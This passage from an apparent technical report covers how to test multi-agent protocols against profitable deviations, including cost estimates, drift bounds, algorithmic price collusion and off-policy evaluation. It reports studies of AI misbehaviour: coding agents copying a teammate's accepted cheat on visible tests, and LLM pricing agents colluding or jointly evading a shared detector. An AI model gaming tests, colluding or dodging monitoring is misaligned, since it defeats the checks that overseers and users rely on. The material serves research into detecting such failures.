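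Inaccurate bids would reduce the payoff against less predictable rivals. Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A bid that misses the true value by e then lowers the expected payoff by e²/200. The smaller model's bids were 0.93 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 5.43, so its expected loss would be about 0.15, while a truthful bidder would earn 40.5. Bidding truthfully 1 time in 30 instead of 30 times in 30 therefore corresponds to a regret of less than half a per cent of the payoff.

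The study also shows how errors in reading the agents' replies can distort a payoff. In the first auction run, the program took the first number in each reply as the bid, but the bid came last, so Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful than it was. In free-form bargaining, an early version of the program put the smaller model's agreement rate at 70 per cent. Correcting the program raised the rate to 90 per cent, and reading the remaining failures by hand raised it to about 97 per cent. A program that misreads one policy's messages more often than another's can produce a false deviation gain, so analysts should read a sample of transcripts from both policies.

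Neither task was a deviation test, because no agent switched policy while the others kept theirs. To run one, an analyst could leave two bidders unchanged, give the third a prompt such as "win as cheaply as you can", and draw new values for every auction.

### When one model advises many agents

A deviation, as defined so far, is a switch by one agent alone, but agents that share a model sometimes change together. If an update leads one of them to mark every job urgent, it will probably lead the others to do the same.

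*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, May 2026) therefore treats the provider as the player. Each provider advises a fixed share of a large population of clients, who meet at random and follow their provider's advice. The provider wants the highest total payoff for its own clients. The paper proves that in a single round, treating providers as the players can change the game's equilibria only if some provider advises more than one role in the same interaction, such as both buyers and sellers.

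One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma. Two clients each lose 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. Provider A advises 90 per cent of the clients in each role, and provider B advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, A tells its clients to cooperate and B tells its clients to defect. A's clients then lose 2.3 on average, and B's lose 0.4. The table shows what happens if some of A's clients defect instead.

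| Who switches to defection | Average payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One client of A | −0.4 for that client | +1.9 for that client |
| All of A's clients in one role | −2.7 for all of A's clients | −0.4 |
| All of A's clients | −4.0 for all of A's clients | −1.7 |

Provider A cannot gain by changing its advice, although a test of single agents would classify cooperation as unstable because a client that defects gains 1.9. Nine times out of ten, that client's partner is another of A's clients, who loses 3. The expected loss to A's other clients is therefore 2.7, which is more than the gain. With these payoffs and a rival whose clients defect, cooperation remains A's best advice as long as A advises at least half the clients.

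Sharing a model can also make a stable protocol unstable. Suppose the shared service looks for cheating by comparing each agent's share of urgent jobs with the average. A single agent that marks everything urgent stands out, but if most agents run on the same model and all start doing it, the average rises and the comparison no longer exposes them. Halpern's game, in which any two players who switch together double their earnings, has the same structure.

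The analyst therefore needs a joint-deviation test as well as the usual one:

1. Group together the agents that a single decision can change, such as all the agents of one operator or all those that use one provider's model.
2. Simulate the system with everyone complying, then with one group following a different policy while all the other agents stay the same.
3. Calculate the joint gain, which is the group's total payoff after the switch minus its total payoff from complying.
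4. Search for coordinated policies too, in which only some members switch or members in different roles do different things.

The protocol passes if no single agent and no group can gain more than the tolerance by breaking it. The test must cover both because a user can change one agent's instructions and a provider can change thousands of agents at once.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that an analyst could adapt for step 4. All the sellers in a simulated market share one prompt. After each round of simulations, another language model reads the market records and rewrites the prompt. In a joint-deviation test, the analyst would give the rewritten prompt only to the group under test.

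Shaki and colleagues describe a possible future, but providers today mostly train models to give each user a useful answer, and people don't always follow advice. If a model helps each client without considering the effect on its other clients, the relevant gain is 1.9 and cooperation may collapse.

Shared models also make punishment harder. In another example from the paper, each of three providers advises 80 per cent of the clients in one role and 10 per cent in each of the other two. If slightly too many clients in one role break the rules, any of the three providers could be responsible. Shaki and colleagues nevertheless proved that sufficiently patient providers can get as close as they like to any achievable outcome in which each provider receives more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They can do this in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for any epsilon above zero.

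In this construction, providers take turns under review, and the provider under review makes secret test moves at random times. If behaviour changes by more than that provider could have caused alone, another provider must be involved, and the review moves to the next provider. If the changes are small enough for that provider to have caused but happen too often, the others punish it. Requiring agents to disclose which model they use would be much simpler, if the system could enforce it.

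### What would a full test cost?

Earlier, Hoeffding's inequality gave 59,800 runs per policy for a test of compliance and 100 deviations, or about 6.04 million runs for all 101 policies. At an assumed price of 5 cents per run, the test would cost about $302,000. Blando and colleagues' language-model simulation took 446 seconds per run. At that speed, the test would take about a month with 1,000 simulations running at once.

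Five cents a run may be too low. If two agents each make 50 decisions, a run takes 100 model calls, which leaves a twentieth of a cent per call. At $1 a run, the same test would cost $6 million.

The table applies the earlier methods for saving runs to the same 101 policies.

| Design | Runs | Cost at 5 cents a run | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound each payoff separately | 6.04 million | $302,000 | – |
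| Bound the differences directly | 3.02 million | $151,000 | – |
| Estimate the variance from the runs | 0.72 million | $36,000 | Payoffs must vary as little as in the shared computing service |
| Accept six times the error | 0.17 million | $8,400 | Tolerance must be at least a fifth of the payoff range |
| Screen all policies, then retest the best | 0.16 million | $8,200 | Can show that a deviation pays, but not that none does |

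An operator with $10,000 can therefore look for a profitable deviation or rule out very large gains from deviating, but can't afford to rule out small gains unless payoffs vary very little.

Mammadli and colleagues found that in their games the share of detectable differences between models stopped rising at about 150 runs per pairing. This doesn't mean that 150 runs are enough for a deviation test. With a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the smallest difference they can expect to detect is

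2.8 × √( [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / M ).

K is the number of runs against each of M opponents, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two models' scores against a given opponent, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' scores varies from one opponent to another. More runs shrink only the term with K, so adding runs barely helps once the ω² term dominates. In a deviation test the opponents are fixed in advance, so there is no ω² term and more runs keep improving the estimate.

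Model calls account for most of the expense, so the cheapest designs make fewer of them. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) reports 298,357 games in 15 days, using agents that combined fixed rules with a limited number of calls to Claude Sonnet 5. Even at that rate, 6.04 million runs would take ten months. The payoffs come from agents that combine rules with a model, so they are useful only if the deployed agents work the same way.

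Another option is to write the deviations as ordinary code, which takes almost no compute to run. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies written as code. The compliant agents still need model calls unless the analyst replaces those agents with a surrogate, an imitation that takes little compute. An analyst can run millions of searches against a surrogate and then test the best deviations on the real model.

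A surrogate can help to find a deviation but is a poor basis for ruling one out, because small errors build up over a run. Under He and Parker's formula for errors in transition probabilities, an error of 0.01 per round over 50 rounds can change a payoff by about 12.5 times the largest reward for one round. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) saves simulation differently, by filling its payoff tables with predictions from a regression, so its verdict also depends on how well the regression fits.

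Using the same environment seed across games helps less with language models than with conventional agents. Piche and colleagues group training games that share a seed, so that differences in payoff come only from the agents' actions. But a language model usually samples its words at random, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge after the first message.

### Has anyone run the whole test?

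The closest 2026 study is *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, by Luo, Schoepflin and Wang. It simulates two firms that set prices repeatedly, and each can compete or keep prices high. It combines two models, three prompts and four kinds of earlier experience into 24 strategies, then selects six that use GPT-5 mini for the final comparison. It runs each pairing 40 times and measures payoffs at round 50. It allows only four price levels because of the cost of model calls.

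Two of the six strategies were equilibria when both firms used them, and both kept profits close to those of a monopoly. One is an instruction to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it, along with a history of play against tit-for-tat. The other gives no strategic advice but includes a history of play against a program that colludes reliably. Against an equilibrium mix of these two, the other four strategies earned between 0.047 and 0.059 less, with 95 per cent margins below 0.01, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison rules out a gain only from switching to another of the six strategies, and Luo and colleagues limit their conclusion to those six.

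They already had most of what they needed for a wider search. To see how easily an opponent could exploit each strategy, they asked the model for a price 16 times in every state, where a state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With four price levels there are 16 states, so this takes only 256 queries per strategy. They then calculated the best response to the estimated policy. They used these best responses to classify the strategies but did not add them to the final game. The estimates are rough, since 16 answers can leave a standard error of 0.125 in a probability, and they ignore everything before the last round. Even so, an analyst could run the calculated best response against the real model and measure its gain on fresh runs.

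Other studies build payoff tables from language-model play. *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates payoffs from simulated conversations between phone scammers and bots that waste their time, then solves the table for an equilibrium. *CoopEval* (2026) has each player choose a model to play on its behalf. In both studies, the players choose from a fixed set of options. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) proves a bound on regret when payoffs are estimated by simulation, but for games between a network's attacker and defender. No empirical-game study of language-model agents published in 2026 appears to combine a search for new deviations with a confidence bound on the largest gain.

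### From the simulator to the deployed system

A simulation of conventional agents can run the same code as the real system, but with language models, the model may change even when the code stays the same. Luo and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier finding that language models collude without any special history, because the original models were no longer available. Newer models given a similar prompt mostly set competitive prices. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (2026) tested 25 models on a set of 38 games, designed so that others can repeat the tests as new models appear.

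Simulations also tend to simplify what agents can say and whom they meet. In Mammadli and colleagues' games, agents submit moves and cannot persuade or threaten each other. Albayaydh and Zhao tested only agents that shared a model, although A2A exists partly so that different companies' agents can deal with one another. A service that admits agents based on five models has 15 possible pairings, counting two copies of the same model as a pairing, and a protocol might be stable in only some of them.

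A verdict therefore applies only to the models, prompts and pairings tested, and changing any of them requires a new test. An operator that changed models every three months and ran the $302,000 test each time would spend about $1.2 million a year.

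## Does the verdict hold when the other agents keep learning?

The same deviation can earn a different amount once the other agents learn or the environment changes. In the shared service, always overusing loses 0.70 when the operator detects half of all overuse. If a software update lowers the detection probability to 0.2, always overusing gains 0.52, and a protocol that passed the test should now fail.

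More runs of the old system would only make the wrong answer more precise. Suppose an analyst has 100,000 runs from before the update and adds 10,000 from after it. The average gain over all the runs is about −0.59, with a standard error below 0.01, so the protocol still seems safe. It would take about 135,000 new runs to make the average positive. Yet the first 10,000 new runs alone are enough to show that an agent gains from overuse.

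### Which changes fit inside a larger game?

When a change in the environment follows a rule that the analyst can write down, the analyst can include the rule in the game and its current setting in the state. Suppose the detection probability switches between 0.5 and 0.2 with a 1 per cent chance at each step, and the agents can see the current value. An agent that overuses only while detection is weak gains 0.48 if the run starts with weak detection and 0.04 if it starts with strong detection. Compliance is therefore not an equilibrium of this larger game, and that verdict holds however often the detector switches. An update that nobody foresaw has no such rule, so the analyst has to change the simulator and rerun the test.

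The other agents' learning can sometimes be treated the same way. If a rival updates its policy during play by a known rule, whatever it has learned so far is part of the state, and the analyst can run the simulation with learning switched on. But when a company retrains its model on new data, nothing in the game determines the new policy. Estimates made against the old policy no longer apply, except within the limits derived below.

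Other agents may also respond to the deviation itself. Tit-for-tat, for example, follows a fixed policy but retaliates against a defector. An analyst who replayed the other agents' actions from compliant runs would remove this retaliation and overstate the gain from deviating. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) treats a deployed language-model agent as having a fixed policy of this kind, since its prompt determines how it responds to past play. It also models agents that detect a defection and change strategy, which more capable language models may learn to do. A simulation can include that change if it happens within a run. If an operator reads about the deviation and rewrites the agents' prompts a week later, the analyst needs either a model of the operator or a new test.

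Finally, training the same algorithm twice on the same game can produce different policies. The analyst can treat the training run as a random draw made before play begins, and test policies from many runs. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that repeating the training to see whether the result has changed cannot reliably detect drift. Many games have several equilibria, so a second run can reach a different one even if the environment has not changed.

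### A bound on drift

When the other agents' policies have changed only slightly, the old result still limits how much an agent can gain by breaking the protocol. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let g be the discount factor. Let ρ be the largest change, in any state, in the probability of any set of joint actions by the other agents, a measure called total variation. If a single rival used to cooperate 90 per cent of the time and now cooperates 88 per cent, ρ is 0.02.

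Now take any fixed policy for the deviator and compare its payoff before and after the change:

1. At each step, the analyst can draw the old and new joint actions together so that they differ with probability at most ρ.
2. Once they differ, the two runs may separate for good. The rewards from that step onward are worth between 0 and 1/(1 − g), so the separation changes their value by at most 1/(1 − g).
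3. The discounted sum of the chances of separating is at most ρ(1 + g + g² + …), or ρ/(1 − g).

Multiplying the last two quantities shows that the payoff changes by at most ρ/(1 − g)². A deviation gain is the difference between two payoffs, which can move in opposite directions, so

change in deviation gain ≤ 2ρ / (1 − g)².

With a discount factor of 0.9, this is 200ρ. The bound holds for every deviation, so it also applies to regret. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022) proves a bound of the same form for a single payoff, with a constant twice as large because it allows negative rewards.

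The same argument works for changes in the environment, with ρ as the largest shift in the next-state probabilities. In the shared service, lowering the detection probability from 0.31 to 0.30 makes ρ equal to 0.01, so the bound allows the gain to change by 2. The gain from constant overuse changes by only 0.044, about one forty-fifth as much. The change is smaller partly because the payoff from complying stays the same, since the detector never acts against a compliant agent. Also, one extra detection leads to a short period of congestion, while the bound allows for the loss of every later reward.

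Some games come close to the bound. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until the others take a certain action, after which it earns nothing. If the probability of that action rises from 0 to 0.001, the agent's payoff falls from 10 to about 9.9. That drop is almost the full 100ρ the bound allows for one payoff. A tighter bound therefore needs more information about the game.

One useful piece of information is how strongly the other agents' actions affect the next state. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, uses a measure called transition sensitivity, the most that one player's change of action can shift the next-state probabilities. Let τ (tau) be the corresponding figure for all the other agents together. A changed joint action then alters the reward at that step by at most 1 and the value of later play by at most gτ/(1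 − g). This gives

change in deviation gain ≤ 2ρ × [1 + gτ/(1 − g)] / (1 − g).

At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 38ρ if τ is 0.1 and 20ρ if the others cannot affect the state. In a busy network with thousands of small users, τ may be low for any one user, but the limit depends on τ for all the users whose policies changed.

### When to test again

Suppose a test has shown that no deviation gains more than 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.2. The verdict holds as long as drift in the other agents' policies adds no more than 0.1 to that gain. Since a shift of size ρ can add up to 200ρ, the policies may shift by at most 0.0005. If they shift by up to 0.0001 a day, the analyst has to test again after five days.

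A shift of 0.0005 is one changed action in 2,000. Detecting it by sampling actions would take millions of queries in every state, so the analyst would need to read the action probabilities directly from the old and new models. Almost any retraining could exceed this limit, so the simplest safe schedule is to test after every retraining and use the drift bound only for small, measured changes between retrainings.

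It also helps to know in advance which changes would reverse the verdict. In the shared service, compliance remains an equilibrium as long as the detection probability is at least 0.306, so an operator who monitors the detector need not repeat the whole test when detection falls from 0.50 to 0.45. For a larger system, the analyst can repeat the search at several values of whichever parameter seems most likely to change.

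Jiang and colleagues studied how to schedule tests when the game changes. To test a set of policies, they train a best response for each agent and measure how much the agent gains by switching to it on fresh runs. The policies pass if the largest measured gain is at most 1.5ε, where ε is the accuracy setting. If the game stays fixed, then with high probability the test accepts policies whose largest true gain is at most ε and rejects those whose largest true gain is above 2ε. Changes in the game during the test add an error proportional to the total change, so a slow test in a fast-changing game may not distinguish the two cases.

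If the total drift is known, their algorithm learns an equilibrium, follows it for a fixed period and then restarts. For a given accuracy, that period is proportional to the square root of a ratio: the amount of play needed to learn the equilibrium, divided by the rate of drift. When the game drifts four times as fast, the algorithm restarts twice as often.

If the drift rate is unknown, the algorithm mixes short tests for large gains with long tests for small ones. A test for a gain twice as large takes a quarter as long, and the algorithm schedules it about twice as often. It can then catch a severe change quickly without spending all its time on precise tests. However, the bound on average regret shrinks slowly as the drift slows. With a known drift rate and the fastest learning methods considered, the bound is proportional to the fourth root of the drift rate, so halving the bound requires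 a game that changes one sixteenth as fast.

A further drawback of testing in a live system is that an agent has to carry out the deviation. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the players must repeat a very bad joint action many times to confirm a very small gap. In a simulator, the same test uses only computing time.

### Forced price cuts

Pricing algorithms are the best-studied case of learned policies that react to a deviation. Calvano et al. (2020) simulated two firms whose algorithms choose among 15 prices after seeing both firms' last prices. The algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state. They learned to charge well above the competitive price, earning on average 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

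To find out why neither firm cut its price, the researchers waited until learning had settled, then forced one algorithm to undercut for a single period while its rival kept following its learned policy. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13 per cent in response, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to their previous level within five to seven periods. Across 1,000 training sessions, the most tempting one-period cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. Cuts of other sizes were almost always unprofitable too, typically reducing the discounted profit of the firm that made them by 3 to 4 per cent.

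Calvano et al. also tested a market that another competitor enters and leaves at random, and included its presence in the state. The algorithms then reached an equilibrium in less than 10 per cent of sessions, compared with about half in the original market, and retaliation was often too mild to make price cuts unprofitable. The changing market can be modelled as a larger fixed game, but the algorithms' policies were less stable in that game. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) also reports high prices when changes in demand are visible, but the algorithms switched abruptly between punishment and cooperation after a deviation.

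Forcing a single price cut tests very few of the possible deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms and found that the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of them. They then calculated the exact best response to each frozen rival, which takes little computation with only 225 states. Switching to this response raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average and by as much as 93.7 per cent. Both algorithms were already playing best responses in only one pair.

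This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that half the sessions were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that Calvano et al. checked only single changes of action along the usual path of prices, while the profitable plans leave that path and keep deviating. The training also differed, because the original study trained agents until their policies were stable. When the researchers did the same with five pairs, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that longer training explains only part of the difference.

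The two studies also disagree about whether the rival's response is a punishment. Calvano et al. argue that it is, partly because both prices fall further after a small cut, which they think would be odd if the system were just returning to its resting point. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that when they forced one firm to raise its price, the rival also cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same path. This disagreement doesn't matter for a deviation test, because a response that costs the deviator more than it gains deters the deviation even if the policy reacts the same way to everything.

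The 17.5 per cent gain is against a rival whose policy stays frozen. A rival that resumed learning might adapt, but this type of learning takes thousands of periods. At the study's discount factor of 0.95, periods after the first 200 carry less than 0.01 per cent of the payoff's weight, so a deviator could profit long before the rival had learned much. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies faster learners, including markets with three of them. Its tests again force a price cut for one period and then return the deviator to its old policy, so they could miss the longer plans that were profitable here.

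### Do language models retaliate?

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models told to maximise long-run profit also charged more than the competitive price. Each firm's price tended to follow its rival's earlier price, which is consistent with retaliation. In another test, they reset a simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged substantially more. This shows that worries about a price war can raise prices, but it doesn't measure how much an agent would earn by cutting its price.

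Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured this directly by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and comparing the two versions. They gave both versions the same random seeds, including those the language models use to choose words. When no price cut was forced, copies on the researchers' own servers agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of model calls. Copies that used OpenAI's service agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent, which made the measured gains noisier.

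The table shows how far a rival cut its price for each unit of the deviator's cut. A firm that maximised only its current profit would cut its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit. Each row for the small model Qwen3-0.6B comes from one training run, with two copies of the trained agent playing each other. Gains are in units of one period's competitive profit.

| Pricing agent | Rival's response | Result for the deviator |
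|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.30 | Loses |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0.00 | Gains 0.39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheats | 1.00 | Loses 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted without further training | 1.01 | No clear gain or loss |

Agents trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep their own price high but not to match price cuts, because tit-for-tat never cuts first. Agents trained against a cheating rival learned to match cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of agent charged almost the same price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. An analyst could not have told from prices and profits alone which pair was vulnerable to a 10 per cent price cut.

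Even the pair that matched price cuts was not in equilibrium, because cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. The result also varied between training runs, and only four of the nine runs against the cheating rival produced agents that kept prices high and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

Of the nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals' price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behaviour. Open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price.

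### Partners from different training runs

Most of these experiments test agents with their training partners or copies of themselves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen Q-learning agents from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Agents that had learned the same high price with their original partners did no better when paired with each other, because they had learned different responses to every other combination of prices.

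Calvano et al. tried a similar exchange while the agents kept learning. Profits first fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. An estimate made before the exchange, with the old pair, or just after it, while the new pair was still adapting, would therefore not show where profits settle.

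Agents that train together can also develop conventions that outsiders do not know. In the opinion game that Seier and colleagues studied, agents rewarded for agreement could all learn to make the same guess before receiving any information. Seier and colleagues prevented this by randomly swapping the labels 0 and 1 for each agent in every episode, so no agent could rely on a shared preference for one label. This removes conventions based on labels, but it can't be applied to the price responses above, which have no such symmetry.

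If a protocol will govern agents from separate developers, the analyst should test agents from separate training runs. Ten runs give 45 pairings of different runs, and each may have a different best response. The average gain across pairings is useful to a deviator that doesn't know which partner it will meet, but one that recognises its partner may choose its policy accordingly, so the analyst should also report the largest gain for any pairing.

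### How one accepted cheat spreads

Language-model agents can change their behaviour within minutes, without retraining, because they respond to what they read. Vaid placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work and told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". In the main team experiment, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating submission marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

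The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A protocol's stability may therefore depend on how many agents use each model.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, this time without acceptance labels. On the first problem, the cheating rate rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. Vaid did not assign the later cheaters, so part of this gap could have other causes, such as some problems being easier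 to cheat on.

The agents' weights were fixed throughout, and so were their policies in the game-theoretic sense, because a policy includes the response to everything an agent has seen. But an analyst who estimated the others' behaviour from compliant runs would have put their cheating rate at 4 per cent, while the rate after an accepted cheat was 94 per cent. Treating this difference as drift would make ρ at least 0.9, far too large for the drift bound to be useful. The simulator has to include the shared record and let the other agents read it.

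Imitation can change whether an agent gains by deviating. Suppose the shared service has two agents and the operator detects each overuser independently with probability 0.2. If the second agent always complies, the first gains 0.52 by always overusing. If the second agent copies it from the next step onward, the operator detects at least one of them 36 per cent of the time. Congestion becomes more frequent, and the first agent loses about 0.13 compared with when both comply. In Vaid's programming task, one agent's cheating did not reduce another's chance of acceptance, so imitation did not cause this kind of loss.

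How long the effect lasts determines where a simulated run should begin and end. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those who had seen a cheat accepted still cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Clearing every agent's memory between runs may therefore hide a lasting effect in a system that keeps long conversations.

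The order of events also matters. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record had labelled as accepted. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. A simulation that includes the penalty but omits the delay before an audit could make the protocol look safer than it is.

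### Checking the gain again and again

An analyst who expects the policies to change will want to keep running simulations with the latest ones and check the estimated gain regularly. With ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value rises from 5 per cent for a single check to about 19 per cent for ten equally spaced checks.

Kueffner and colleagues avoided this problem by using confidence sequences. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − alpha, all contain the true value.

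A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to give the k-th look an error probability of alpha / [k(k + 1)]. These probabilities never add up to more than alpha, however many looks there are. In the shared service, with 10,000 new runs before each look, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039 at the tenth look. An ordinary interval from the same 100,000 runs would have a margin of 0.026, so allowing for repeated looks makes the interval about 50% wider.

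This controls the error from checking the data repeatedly, but it doesn't correct for drift. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) states the usual guarantee for identically distributed data with one fixed mean. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) allows the target to change as data arrive, so a sequence can track, for example, the average of all the gains so far. But after the update to the shared service, that average remained negative while the current gain was positive, so an interval could contain that average and still give the wrong verdict.

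The analyst can still use a confidence sequence to detect a change in the gain. After 100,000 runs at the old detection rate, the interval would be centred near −0.70. After 10,000 more at the new rate, it would be centred near −0.59, and the two intervals would not overlap. A constant gain would lie in every interval, except with probability alpha, so the analyst can conclude that the gain has changed, discard the old runs and start a new sequence.

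If the gain drifts gradually, it should be estimated from a moving window that keeps only the most recent runs. Shortening the window removes outdated runs but increases sampling error. Suppose the gain rises by at most 0.000001 with each run. For a single look at alpha = 0.05, the combined error limit in the shared service is lowest with a window of about 40,000 runs, at 0.061 (0.041 from sampling and 0.020 from drift). The limit is 0.087 with 10,000 runs and 0.076 with 100,000. Looking at the window regularly requires wider margins, because each look needs its own share of alpha.

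The limit on drift must come from outside the sequence, such as from a measured change in the other agents' policies combined with the drift bound. A sequence also covers only the deviations that the analyst keeps simulating, so the analyst needs to search for deviations again even if the estimated gain falls.

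## Can the check be run on deployment logs instead of a simulator?

Deployment logs record what agents did and earned in the real environment, so they contain none of the errors that a simulator can introduce. But a deviation test requires an estimate of what an agent would earn by breaking the protocol, and logs of agents that follow the protocol contain almost no evidence about that.

In the shared service, compliant agents never cause congestion, so their logs look the same whether the operator would detect every case of overuse or none, no matter how many runs are logged. Constant overuse loses 1.72 if every case is detected and gains 2.00 if none is.

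Deployment logs are useful when they include some departures from the protocol. These may occur because agents make mistakes or choose actions at random, or because the operator has them deviate now and then. The analyst then has to use these scattered departures to estimate what an agent would earn by deviating consistently.

### Reweighting the logged runs

Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation: estimating one policy's payoff from records of another. The basic method is importance weighting. For each step of a logged run, the analyst takes the probability that the deviating policy would choose the recorded action and divides it by the probability that the logged policy gave that action. Multiplying these ratios together gives the run's weight, and

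estimated payoff = average over all runs of (weight × return).

The estimate is right on average if the logged policy has some chance of taking each action the deviation requires. The weight depends only on the deviator's actions, because the other agents follow the same policies in both cases and their probabilities cancel. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know those probabilities.

Suppose a deviation always takes three particular actions, each of which the logged agent takes with probability 0.05, and the two policies are otherwise the same. Only one run in 8,000 contains all three actions, since 0.05³ = 1/8,000. That run has a weight of 8,000, and all other runs have a weight of zero.

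A log of 100,000 runs would contain 12 or 13 matching runs. Even if all of them returned exactly 6, chance variation in their number would give the estimate a standard error of 1.7. Averaging only the matching runs removes this error but leaves the analyst with the equivalent of a dozen simulations. The log would need about 253 million runs to contain 31,600 matching ones, the number of simulated runs per policy calculated earlier for a single deviation. If the deviation required ten such actions, only one run in 10 trillion would match. Abe and Kaneko (2020) point out in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the variance of this estimator generally grows exponentially with the length of the game.

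Searching the logs for the best deviation makes the problem worse. In 8,000 runs, a three-action deviation of this kind has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing, in which case its estimated payoff is zero. It also has a 2 per cent chance of appearing at least four times, in which case its estimated payoff is about four times too high or more. Among 100 such deviations, there is roughly an 85 per cent chance that at least one is overestimated this badly, and a search would select it.

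The alternative is to fit a model to the logs and use it to calculate the payoff. If the shared service's logs include 1,000 isolated cases of overuse and the operator detected 200 of them, the estimated detection probability is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.013. With this estimate, the equations for the service give a gain of 0.52 from constant overuse, with a standard error of 0.07. The analyst can therefore conclude that an agent would gain from constant overuse, even though no logged agent tried it. But the calculation assumes that the operator is as likely to detect a tenth offence as a first. If the operator watches repeat offenders more closely, the isolated cases would not show it.

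Abe and Kaneko combine the two methods in "doubly robust" estimators, which use a model to predict payoffs and weighted runs to correct the model's errors. They tested these on a two-round version of rock-paper-scissors, estimating how much the players could gain by playing best responses. With 1,000 logged games, the typical error was 15.5 for weighting alone, 4.9 for a model alone and 4.3 for the combination. With 250 games, the combination did worse than the model alone, with an error of 9.0 compared with 7.1.

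All these methods can fail if the logged departures had a cause the analyst doesn't know about. Suppose staff sometimes allow overuse, mostly while the detector is down for maintenance. The logs would then contain many cases of overuse and hardly any detections, and an agent that relied on them would be caught far more often than it expected. The safest way to get departures is therefore to have the system itself choose actions at random and log each action with its probability.

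### What must the logs cover?

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that logs are enough to learn an equilibrium if they meet a condition called unilateral coverage. The logs must include every combination of state and joint action that could arise when one player deviates in any way while the other keeps to its equilibrium policy. They can omit combinations that arise only when both players deviate.

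Cui and Du prove that no weaker condition on the logs is enough, using a game with one round and two actions per player. The table shows the first player's payoffs, which the second player wants to keep low.

| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: top | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First player: bottom | Not in the logs | 0.75 |

If the missing number is 0, top-left is an equilibrium, and the first player would lose 0.25 by switching to "bottom". If it is 1, the same switch gains 0.75, and the equilibrium is bottom-right. The logs include the equilibrium outcome in both cases, but however often it appears, they can't show which case is real. Covering compliant play is therefore not enough, because a single missing deviation can reverse the result of the check.

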